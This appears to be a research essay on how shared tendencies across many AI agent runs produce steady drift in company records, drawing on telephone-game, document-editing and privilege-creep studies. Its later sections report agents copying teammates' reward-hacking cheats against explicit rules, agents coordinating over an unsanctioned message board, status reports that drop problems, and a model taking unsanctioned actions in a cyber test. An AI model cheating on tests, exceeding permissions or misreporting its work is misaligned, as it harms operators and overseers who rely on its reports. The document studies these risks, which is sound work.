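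Models could have changed how scientists write without changing what forecasters predict. An author may keep a model's wording because nothing in it is wrong, but a forecaster knows that the forecast will be judged against the outcome.

### From errors to misaligned actions

These studies measured exam answers, forecasts, package names, metaphors and wording. None of them recorded an agent changing a live system against its operator's wishes. The forecasts show that one model's errors can fall in the same direction across varied questions, with no evident goal. But a model's bias towards "yes" does not predict whether it would add or remove permissions.

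Overgeneralised summaries come closest to the definition of a misaligned action. Users do not want them, and a lack of skill is a poor explanation, because newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Training that rewards confident, readable summaries could produce this tendency, though this is untested. Invented packages look more like a lack of skill, since open-weight models invented 21.7% of the packages they named in the 2024 experiment, while the one Churilov tested in 2026 invented 4.8%.

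People are also more likely to notice some of these errors than a misaligned action. A program that needs a non-existent package usually fails at once, and every question in Spiro's data eventually had an answer. An agent that grants too much access finishes its job without breaking anything. Misaligned actions could therefore have a larger lasting effect than ordinary errors with the same average bias.

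Their direction is also harder to detect if they are rare. Nearly every forecast is at least slightly wrong, so 568 questions were enough to reveal the lean towards "yes". The same number of runs would very probably not reveal the push in the access-list example, where only 2% of runs make an unwanted edit.

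## What happens when one run works on the last run's output

The models in Spiro's study answered each forecasting question from scratch, so an error on one question could not affect the next. But runs that edit shared files start from what earlier runs left. So far, the common push, m, has mostly stayed the same as the access list grew. If runs respond to the list's current state, the push can weaken, disappear or change sign as the list changes.

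### Three ways a list can move

With no push, the list follows a random walk, and with a constant push it drifts steadily. A third possibility is an *attractor*, a state towards which repeated processing by a model moves, whatever the starting point. The simplest equation for this is

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(a − x(t)) + noise

Here x(t) is the value after t steps, a is the attractor, and k is the share of the remaining gap that an average step closes. A step can be one run or a batch of runs.

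If k is 0.1, each step leaves 90% of the gap, so 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, remains after 20 steps. The scatter also stops growing, because each step shrinks the effect of earlier noise by a tenth. If s is the standard deviation of the noise in one step and v is the variance the process settles at, then v = 0.9²v + s², which gives v = s²/0.19 and a scatter of about 2.3s. The drift is therefore predictable and stops at a.

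In the table, each process starts at 0 and s is 1. The number after ± is the scatter.

| Steps | Random walk | Constant push of 10 per step | Pull towards 100, with k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ± 1 | 10 ± 1 | 10 ± 1 |
| 20 | 0 ± 4.5 | 200 ± 4.5 | 88 ± 2.3 |
| 100 | 0 ± 10 | 1,000 ± 10 | 100 ± 2.3 |

The same attractor can push two lists in opposite directions. Suppose the agent treats 400 entries as normal, so its runs grant access freely when a list looks sparse and prune it when it looks crowded. A company's list will grow if it starts with 300 entries and shrink if it starts with 500. Checking whether lists at separate companies all lengthen would therefore show no common direction. The better sign is that the lists become closer in length, which neither a random walk nor a constant push would cause.

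An attractor requires that a run's displacement depend on the state. Even a run that opens only one entry can be indirectly affected by the length of the list. The earlier agent, which grants unneeded access when a missing permission blocks its job, at first adds one surplus entry per 500 runs. If there are only 1,000 such permissions to grant, each addition leaves fewer that could block a later run. After 500,000 runs the list would have about 630 surplus entries, compared with 1,000 under a constant push. After 5,000 runs it would have about 10 in both cases. The pull towards a distant attractor therefore looks like a constant push for a long time.

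The difference matters to anyone who corrects the list. After a correction, a constant push starts the same slow growth again, but a pull is strongest when the list is furthest from a. With k at 0.1, the pull would undo 88% of the correction after 20 steps. Once the list has settled at a, comparing its length with last year's shows no change, even if a is far from the right length.

### Why copying errors can have a common destination

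Psychologists and anthropologists studied this problem long before language models existed, because people also copy stories and habits from each other imperfectly. In *iterated learning*, each person learns from what the previous learner produced. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed in 2007 that a chain of ideal learners converges to their shared *prior*, the beliefs they all had before they learned anything. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths relied on this result in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021). They had people repeat spoken sentences to one another to find out what English speakers expect to hear.

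The same reasoning can apply to runs. Suppose each run has to guess from the latest entry in the access list whether the company's policy is strict or generous. Before reading the entry, it gives "strict" a 10% chance. An entry fits the policy behind it 80% of the time. The run updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a policy at random with those probabilities, and writes a new entry that fits the chosen policy 80% of the time. If the company's policy really is strict, the chance that a run acts on a strict policy is 25% for the first run, 13% for the second and 10% for the third. After that it stays at about 10%, which is the model's prior and doesn't depend on the company's policy.

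The chain stays there because the prior reproduces itself. Write h for a policy and d for an entry. If runs choose policies with probabilities p(h), their entries appear with exactly the frequencies p(d) that the next run expects. Averaging the next run's conclusions over those entries gives

sum over d of p(h | d) p(d) = p(h)

Better evidence slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. If entries fit the policy 99% of the time, each run closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, as in the example with k = 0.1. The chance of a strict policy is still about 20% after 20 runs, but it keeps falling toward the same 10%.

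The proof assumes that the learners share a prior, that each learns only from the one before, and that each chooses hypotheses at random in proportion to their probability. Learners that always choose the likeliest hypothesis can exaggerate the prior. In the example with 80% reliability, such a run would choose "generous" whatever it read, so the strict policy would disappear immediately.

Runs of one model have identical weights, so they meet the condition of a shared prior better than people do. Other conditions are less certain to hold. Besides the last run's output, a deployed run may read written instructions or the file's history, and either can pull it back towards what the company wanted. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) also warns that language models may not have priors in the way people do.

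They prefer *cultural attraction*, a theory associated with the anthropologist Dan Sperber, which doesn't require ideal learners. Sperber argued that people partly reconstruct what they hear instead of copying it. Their errors don't cancel out, because people share a psychology that makes some changes more likely than others. Over many retellings, a story moves towards forms that people tend to reproduce without further change. For language models, the shared weights would correspond to the shared psychology.

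### Telephone games with language models

Perez and colleagues tested this with six models, all now old, including GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3. They told a model to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue a text written by a person. A new instance of the same model then did the same to the result, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers used 20 starting texts and ran five chains for each combination of text, model and instruction, or 1,800 chains in total. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, all of which can rise or fall, so the experiment could show the direction of any drift.

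To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line to the values at the two ends of the chains:

final value = A + c × initial value

If every further 50 steps changed the text in the same way, the process would settle at A/(1 − c), provided c is between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues call this the attractor's position and define its strength as 1 − |c|. For example, if A is 8 and c is 0.2, the attractor is at 10 and has a strength of 0.8. After 50 steps, a text that started at 5 would be at 9, and one that started at 20 would be at 12.

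A very weak pull at each step can add up to a strong one over a whole chain. If each step closes a share k of the gap, then c = (1 − k)⁵⁰, so a strength of 0.5 needs a k of only about 1.4%. A developer who tested the model on single requests could easily miss a pull that small. Tests on single requests can also rank models in the wrong order. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's results were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

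Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. The pull was strongest when the model continued a text, weaker when it took inspiration from one, and weakest when it rephrased one. For the access list, this suggests that a request to tidy up the list leaves much more room for an attractor than a request to add one named permission, which leaves little.

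The direction of drift sometimes depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini made them longer. Training to follow instructions lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for reading difficulty in the two models that the researchers compared before and after this training. A company that switched models might therefore see its documents start to drift in the opposite direction.

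Attractor strength measures how completely a chain loses the influence of its starting text, but not how similar the final texts are. If the final texts varied widely and were unrelated to the originals, c would be 0 and the strength would be 1. The straight line also allows only one attractor, although positivity in the Llama 3 chains ended with two separate peaks. As a check, Perez and colleagues predicted the attractors from the first ten steps and judged by eye that the predictions fitted the texts at step 50.

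Later telephone-game experiments mostly measured how much of the original survived. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item originally reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen off and wrecked a £50,000 car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it had become a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hit it. Translating through French, German or Dutch distorted the texts far less.

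Mohamed and colleagues also varied temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At a temperature near zero, texts translated through French lost a little accuracy in the first two round trips and then stayed stable. At the highest temperature, they kept losing accuracy. Near zero, the model seems to reach a version that it can translate there and back nearly unchanged. That version is still close to the original, so chains that start from different texts probably settle on different versions rather than converging.

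Loss of accuracy is even weaker evidence that texts converge, because two texts could each lose nearly all their original facts without coming to resemble each other. When the texts passed through four other languages in each round, factual accuracy fell to about 5% after ten rounds and 4% after 100. The small drop after round ten is weak evidence that the process was settling down, since a score that low can hardly fall further.

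A 2025 study by Arend Hintze and colleagues, *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, provides better evidence of common attractors. The researchers connected an image generator to a captioning model, so that each caption became the prompt for the next image. Chains with very different starting prompts converged on about a dozen generic motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Because the loop used two models, the motifs may result from the pairing rather than from either model alone.

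Instructions can change the result considerably. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulations that use language models in place of people, reran a telephone game in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning decayed faster, and the decay did not differ significantly from that in a chain told to be as inaccurate as possible. The audit treats such instructions as a flaw because they partly determine the behaviour that researchers claim to discover. But for a company's agents, the instructions are part of the situation, and asking for accuracy is one way to lower k.

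### Twenty edits to one document

Editing documents is closer to maintaining a company's records than rephrasing stories is. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on document editing. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography. It uses real documents, mostly a few thousand words or less, accompanied by related files that the model doesn't need.

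Each task is paired with a second task that undoes it. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and then a new session merges them back into one file in date order. If both sessions do the work perfectly, the result matches the original file. Ten round trips make 20 edits, each in a separate run. In VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content, they rewrite it*, Laban explains that the models do not know whether a step is forward or backward.

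After each round trip, a program compares the document with the original and scores their similarity, where 100 means that nothing important has changed. In a recipe, for example, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
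| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models preserved almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The tools did not help, although the set-up was basic. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without.

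These are ordinary errors. The models were attempting the edits, and nothing suggests the errors were deliberate. The damage was uneven. Critical failures, which Laban and colleagues define as losses of at least ten points in one round trip, account for 80% or more of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in only 38% of its 20-edit sequences.

Rare, large errors make a direction harder to detect. Suppose one agent deletes a single needed entry in a fifth of its runs, and another deletes 20 in one run out of 100. Both have an average displacement of −0.2 per run. Drift equals scatter after four runs for the first agent and after 99 runs for the second.

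GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models scored in the paper, and newer ones have since replaced them. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, from May 2026, gives a loss of 19–34% for strong models. That range matches the five best of the original 19 models, so the report adds no later ones. Current models probably do better, since OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months. Fewer errors per edit would slow the movement towards an attractor but might not move the attractor itself. If k fell from 0.1 to 0.01, a document would need about 210 steps instead of 20 to close 88% of the gap.

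### What a similarity score leaves out

The DELEGATE-52 results show that errors accumulate, but not whether they tend in the same direction. Suppose a set of accounts has 100 payments of $100 each. One model raises 25 of them by $10, which adds $250 to the total. Another raises 13 by $10 and lowers 12 by $10, which adds only $10. If the score is the percentage of correct payments, both models get 75.

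Laban and colleagues assume that a backward edit is very unlikely to undo the exact mistake of the forward edit. This is reasonable, but errors in different payments can still cancel in the total.

In a longer test, GPT-5.4 lost 27 points in the first 20 edits and another 14 in the next 80, though Laban and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. This slowing doesn't show which kind of movement caused the decline either, because all three could produce it. A random walk's average distance from its starting point grows more and more slowly. A constant push eventually alters content that is already wrong, which lowers the score only slightly. A document near an attractor has little further to move.

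The curve is also harder to interpret because the longer test reused the same few tasks. When GPT-5.4 did one task and its reversal ten times, it kept about 87% of the content, compared with 67% when the tasks varied. Laban and colleagues suggest that a model repeating one task settles into a stable but imperfect cycle. This resembles the low-temperature translations, where a text soon reached a form the model could reproduce. Switching to a different task can then disturb that form.

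One of their analyses comes close to measuring direction. They counted the elements in each document, such as ingredients or payments, before and after editing. Missing elements explained 70–73% of the loss for two of the weakest models but 22–27% for the Claude models, whose errors were mostly altered content. However, the calculation caps the ratio of new elements to old ones at 1, so a recipe that gained three ingredients counts the same as one with the right number. Without that cap, the average signed change in the count would show whether a model tends to lengthen or shorten documents.

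A full measurement would involve attempting the same edits repeatedly on many documents and tracking a variable that can rise or fall, such as the number of payments or their total. The average change in that variable would estimate the drift the runs have in common.

To find an attractor, researchers would also have to start from versions set to high and low values, and plot the average change per step against the current value. A random walk would give a flat line at zero, and a constant push would give a flat line above or below zero. A pull would give a downward line with slope −k that crosses zero at a.

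Such a test should include edits that nobody reverses. If a model splits categories too finely and also merges too many of them, the two errors might cancel and return a document to the right number of categories. Most edits at a company are never reversed, so testing only reversed edits would hide a bias that matters in practice.

### Reports written from earlier reports

None of these experiments gave the models a reason to mislead anyone, so they provide little evidence about misaligned actions in a chain. Such actions might appear in status reports, since a reward-seeking agent would probably leave problems out of them. Suppose each run writes its report from the previous one and drops a tenth of the problems still listed. After 20 reports, a list of 50 problems would be down to about six. The list would shrink just as fast whether the omissions were ordinary errors or misaligned actions.

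New problems would hide the loss. If two appear at every step and each report drops a tenth of the old ones, the reported number settles at 20, because each report then adds two problems and drops two. If nobody fixes anything, there are 250 real problems after 100 steps, and the report leaves out 230 of them. Once the number has settled, a manager who compared each report with the one before would see about 20 problems in both.

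## How surroundings can give scattered actions a direction

In the examples so far, any steady movement came from the model, either because its edits were biased or because its runs pulled a document towards some state. But an access list can grow steadily even when the model adds and removes entries equally often, because the people and programs around it affect which edits last.

### Edits that people reverse

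Suppose an agent adds an unwanted entry in 1% of runs and removes a needed one in another 1%, so its average displacement is zero. A wrong removal stops somebody from working, and that person complains. If staff restore half of the removed entries and nobody notices the additions, the average lasting change per run is

0.01 − 0.5 × 0.01 = +0.005

After 500,000 runs, the list has about 2,500 surplus entries, with a scatter of about 87. Drift equals scatter after 600 runs, compared with 5,000 for the slightly biased agent in the earlier example.

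More generally, if the agent makes each kind of mistake with probability p, and people reverse a share u of the additions and a share v of the removals, the push is

m = p(1 − u) − p(1 − v) = p(v − u)

The direction depends only on which mistake people reverse more often. An audit that deleted half of the unwanted additions would leave no push in either direction.

A developer who tested this agent in isolation would correctly find no bias, and so would an auditor who counted its edits in a change log. To detect the drift, the auditor would have to check which edits survived. Replacing the agent with another balanced model would make no difference. If lists lengthen at separate companies, that is also weaker evidence of a shared tendency, because they would all lengthen if users everywhere complained only about lost access.

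Users seem to behave this way. Shen, Shan and Zhou write in *Multiview* that users generally report denied requests but rarely notice or complain about excessive permissions. This general observation doesn't provide values for u and v.

Repairs can add to the push. Shen and colleagues cite a study of real cases in which 38.1% of fixes for denied access introduced a security misconfiguration. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) attributes many such mistakes to trial and error. Shen and colleagues also describe a case in which the most popular answer on a forum was to switch off a web server's access control completely. If 38.1% of the restorations in the example left one extra entry, the push would rise from 0.005 to about 0.007. The extra entries would be human errors prompted by the agent's removals.

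Even correct edits can leave an agent with surplus permissions, because nobody removes a permission when the job that needed it ends. *CreepScope* (2026) calls this *privilege creep* and measures it in a replay of 12 simulated workflows. Granting permissions only as the work required them halved the total excess compared with granting a fixed set for the whole task, but the excess from keeping permissions after their last use was the same under both methods. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them or letting them expire.

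### Losses that stay lost

With files, the same mechanism can work in the opposite direction. If an agent creates unneeded files as often as it deletes needed ones, people can remove the unneeded files but can't always recover the deleted ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, since few people would post about a file they recovered quickly.

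Many of these cases were ordinary errors. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" also stands for that directory. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction, which is closer to a misaligned action.

Spending can rise in a similar way. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures in everyday use of coding tools, 170 of which involved data loss. In one of the 547 failures, an agent set up a database costing $375 a month for a development dataset. The developer found out six months later, from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. A database that was too small would probably have failed much sooner. So an agent that chose oversized and undersized databases equally often could still raise a company's costs, because people would fix the undersized ones first.

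A variable can also return to its correct value while the harm remains. If one run gives a contractor access to the payroll database on Monday and another revokes it on Friday, the access list is back to what it was, but the contractor may have copied the data. Zhong and colleagues make the same point about leaked credentials, which nobody can "unread".

Let an unwanted addition cause average harm A and an unwanted removal average harm B. If each has probability p, the expected harm after N runs is

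Np(A + B)

The balanced agent makes about 10,000 unwanted edits in 500,000 runs. The additions and removals may nearly cancel, leaving the list about the same length, but all 10,000 edits may have done harm. Total harm can only rise, like any count of mistakes, so its growth isn't evidence that the model favours either additions or removals.

### Disorder

Most random changes to a working system make it worse, because there are far more ways for it to be broken than to work. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, apply this reasoning to AI models, comparing an aligned model to a warm pot in a cold room. The pot cools because heat concentrated in one place is a very specific arrangement, and the random motion of molecules leads to less specific ones. A model that behaves as intended is also in a specific configuration, so haphazard changes to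 its weights or memory might spoil it. Their full hypothesis is that this eventually happens even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour using fixed and unreliable tests.

They then criticise their own argument as "suspiciously general". A secretly misaligned model that passes every test is in a specific configuration, just as an aligned model is, so the argument doesn't explain why models would drift from alignment to secret misalignment. There may be many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, which could explain the drift, but they know of no test of this. In a small experiment, they trained two models further on neutral examples. Llama 3 70B showed little change in how often it chose illegal, power-seeking actions. GPT-4o-mini chose them more often at first, then less often. They guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or unimportant in practice.

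Their argument concerns changes to the model, not to the records it edits. Counting possible states still applies to the access list, but the predicted direction depends on how errors happen. Suppose the company has 1,000 accounts and 1,000 resources, which makes a million entries possible, and needs only 10,000 of them. If each error switched a random possible entry on or off, 99% of the first errors would be additions. The list would grow towards 500,000 entries, where additions and removals would be equally likely.

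In real runs, a model doesn't pick from a million possibilities. Suppose instead that each error is equally likely to be an addition or a removal, and that the entry is then chosen at random from those that could be added or removed. The record's length then doesn't change on average. The number of wrong entries rises at first whether errors are drawn this way or from the million possibilities. The argument from disorder therefore supports predicting that unrepaired records will become less accurate, but not that they will become longer or shorter.

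Repair can also stop the decline. If 2% of runs create an error, and each run has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding and fixing any given error, the number of errors levels off at 1,000. Clymer and colleagues note that entropy on Earth need not rise while the sun keeps warming it. Their "suspiciously general" objection also applies to files. Random edits would damage a hidden back door as easily as a safeguard, so they are a poor way to advance any particular goal.

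One of their simulations is more directly relevant to shared files. In a population of 10,000 agents, developers removed the misaligned agents they could detect, so the undetectable ones accumulated. Checks on an access list can have the same effect. If they catch every missing entry but overlook unneeded ones, nearly all remaining errors will be unneeded entries.

### Three reasons why runs agree

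When many runs make the same change, the cause may be their shared weights, a prompt or file they all read, or the example set by earlier runs. A company could try to separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause of the shared change | New model, same prompts and files | Same model, new prompts and files | Same model, other runs' work hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | May stop or reverse | Continues | Continues |
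| Shared prompt or file | May continue | Stops | Continues |
| Example of earlier runs | May continue | Stops until a run sets a new example | Stops |

The causes also combine, since runs respond alike to a shared file partly because they have the same weights. In one experiment by Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The agents had the same model and the same task, so the result can't show which of the two mattered more.

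In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents' actions took a shared direction because each agent faced the same obstacle. The agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. Each responded by adding to the load. They set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second, and in one trial the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

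A file that only one company's runs read makes those runs more correlated, which by the earlier formula widens the scatter.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) separated some of these causes in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that made its code pass anyway had broken an explicit rule, so these experiments provide evidence about misaligned actions, unlike most of the studies of repeated errors.

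Most of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when this file was empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests was accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence. A shared prompt therefore caused the early cheating, since no agent had yet seen another's work.

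In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of that gap could arise because some problems tempted every agent. In other experiments, Vaid controlled for this by choosing what each agent saw. Adding one accepted cheat to the file had these effects:

| Model | Cheated with no cheat in the file | Cheated with one accepted cheat |
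|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So some models follow an example more readily than others.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating by gpt-5.6-luna fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them a method that passes the test.

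To study how cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no label marked any work as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Seeing honest teammates fail also had an influence, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six such failures, while none cheated after seeing an empty file.

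Agents did not reliably keep cheating once the example was gone. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Separate runs usually start fresh, so a bad example would have to remain in the files they read to influence them. An access list entry that grants too much access does remain there, and an agent in a later run may take its presence as a sign that the company approved it.

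All the tasks in these experiments were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results show how strongly agents can follow a bad example, but not how often one would appear in a company's files.

### When copying grows and when it dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when copied cheating should grow. Suppose a small share x of the programs that pass the tests contain a cheat, and the next agent reads k programs chosen at random. The chance that one of them contains a cheat is about kx. If the agent copies it with probability θ, and without a cheat in view writes a passing program with probability u, the share in the next round is about

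(kθ / u) × x

Cheating grows if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, this ratio is 0.63 on easy tasks, where u is 0.8, and 1.25 on hard tasks, where u is 0.4. The ratio is higher on hard tasks because they produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. The experiments broadly matched this. Across all tasks, honest work generally diluted the cheating along a chain of agents, but on hard tasks the cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. In one model's chains, the comments justifying the cheat also became more persuasive.

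Copying can also turn an early accident into a lasting direction. Suppose the first two unwanted edits to the access list are one addition and one removal, and each later unwanted edit is of the same kind as a randomly chosen earlier one. In this process, known as Pólya's urn, the share of additions eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. At one company, 80% of 10,000 unwanted edits might be additions, leaving 6,000 surplus entries. At another, the share might be 30%, leaving the list 4,000 entries too short. Each company would see a steady trend, but the average net change across many companies would be zero.

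### Anderson's two routes

Runs that copy each other's work are not independent, but they are still uncoordinated if no run left the work as a message. In one of Vaid's experiments, seeing a cheater's code was enough to lead other agents to cheat. Adding a chat message in which the cheater endorsed its approach made no difference, as 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 of 84 without it. Anthropic found that competing sales agents with no direct means of communication still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public listings board. This case is harder to classify, because a price is an ordinary change to shared state unless an agent sets it as a signal. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 were clearly coordinating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them, in separate sandboxes,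 used an unsanctioned message board.

Anderson describes two ways many runs could begin to misbehave at about the same time. In *agent-agent spread*, a misaligned idea or behaviour passes from one agent to another. In *environment-agent spread*, agents share an environment, such as a company's main codebase or a popular website, and something in it makes each of them misaligned. The second route needs no contact between runs, so it can affect uncoordinated ones. The change could also be sudden, because every run that opened the same file could be affected on the same day. The cause would be in the files rather than the weights, and removing it would stop the effect on new runs.

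Redwood Research thinks the most plausible way for consistent, adversarial misalignment to arise in the near future is by spreading during deployment, though it considers this quite unlikely with current models. It gives the example of a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X.

It is uncertain how strong such spread can become. Anderson points out that OpenAI's agents probably would not have found the message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Contact with other agents may have mainly helped them justify what they were doing.

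Some experiments suggest that ideas can easily be stopped from spreading between agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to write messages that would persuade agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. A short warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune to them. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. Many messages also changed as agents put them into their own words, and one that began by promoting American dominance ended up stressing how much the agents depended on Linux.

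How often the message spread also depended on where an agent stored it. An agent infected the next one 55% of the time if the message was in the file that the software loads into the agent's instructions at the start of each session. The rate was 17% for any other file, mostly because the agent never tried to pass the message on. Anderson suggests that results like these may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread among real agents.

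Warnings also worked in Vaid's experiments, but much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. When one of six teammates had cheated and the file had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, and 82% if the file marked it as accepted. A mind virus has to get an agent to do something unrelated to its task, whereas an accepted cheat shows the agent how to finish the task it already has. An overly broad permission that once let a stalled job finish is more like an accepted cheat than a mind virus.

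## Whether a steady drift can do the work of a goal

An attacker who breaks into the company's systems gains as much from 1,000 surplus permissions if thousands of runs added them out of habit as if an agent had planned them. A shared tendency might therefore do harm that people usually expect only from a model with a consistent bad goal. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Runs of the model share an average push on some variable of the persistent state.
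2. A large enough change in that variable does serious harm.
3. Nothing offsets the push before the change becomes that large.
4. The outcome therefore resembles what a consistent goal would have produced.

If the premises are true, the harm follows without any goal. But an agent with a goal would work to make them true, by choosing a variable that matters and getting around obstacles. If the agent has only a habit, the premises will be true only by luck or because of something in the situation.

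### A small bias in promotions

*Male-Female Differences: A Computer Simulation*, published by Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich in 1996, is a well-known example. Their simulated company had eight levels, from 500 posts at the bottom to 10 at the top, and began with equal numbers of men and women. Everyone had a randomly drawn performance score. In each round 15% of the staff left, and the highest scorers at each level filled the vacancies above. Men's scores included a bonus just large enough for sex to explain 1% of the variance. Once the original staff had all left, women held 35% of the top posts. When sex explained 5% of the variance, they held 29%.

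Women held 35% of the top positions, or about 0.54 women for every man. Seven promotions separate the bottom level from the top, so each promotion multiplied the ratio of women to men by about 0.915 on average. A single promotion at that rate would turn an even split into one with 48% women, which hardly anyone would notice. The simulation had no goal of creating an imbalance, but the result looks like what a policy against promoting women would produce.

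The simulation meets all three premises by design. The bonus is the same at every level, it affects who runs the company, and nobody corrects it. The bias also compounds, because each round of promotions selects from the people promoted in the previous round. Surplus permissions on an access list mostly add up rather than compound, so the same small bias would take longer to have a large effect.

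### How likely the premises are

There is still little evidence that misaligned actions push in a common direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could be about 11% to 35%, but some runs coordinated, so the uncertainty is greater.

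Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and similar incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. All runs could share those habits, but neither habit implies that the runs would change a company's records in a particular direction.

The drift also has to affect something that matters to the outcome. Suppose a disaster requires five conditions at once, such as broad permissions, sparse logs, weak monitoring, missing backups and reassuring reports. An agent that wanted the disaster would try to bring about all five. If a model without a goal had an unrelated habit affecting each condition, and each habit was equally likely to help or harm, the chance that all five were harmful would be 1 in 32. A single habit of removing obstacles would make that chance much higher, because permission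 limits, logs and monitors can all get in the way of a job.

A model that habitually overstates success in its research could lead developers to trust a bad safeguard, as in Anthropic's February example of coherent misalignment, but the exaggerations would compound only if each study built on the last. If 70 studies each measure how long a safeguard lasts between failures and each overstates it by 1%, their average is only 1% too high. If each study instead takes the previous estimate and raises it by 1%, the final figure is about twice the true one. Unlike a model with a goal, a model with only this habit would not then exploit the safeguard, though an outside attacker might.

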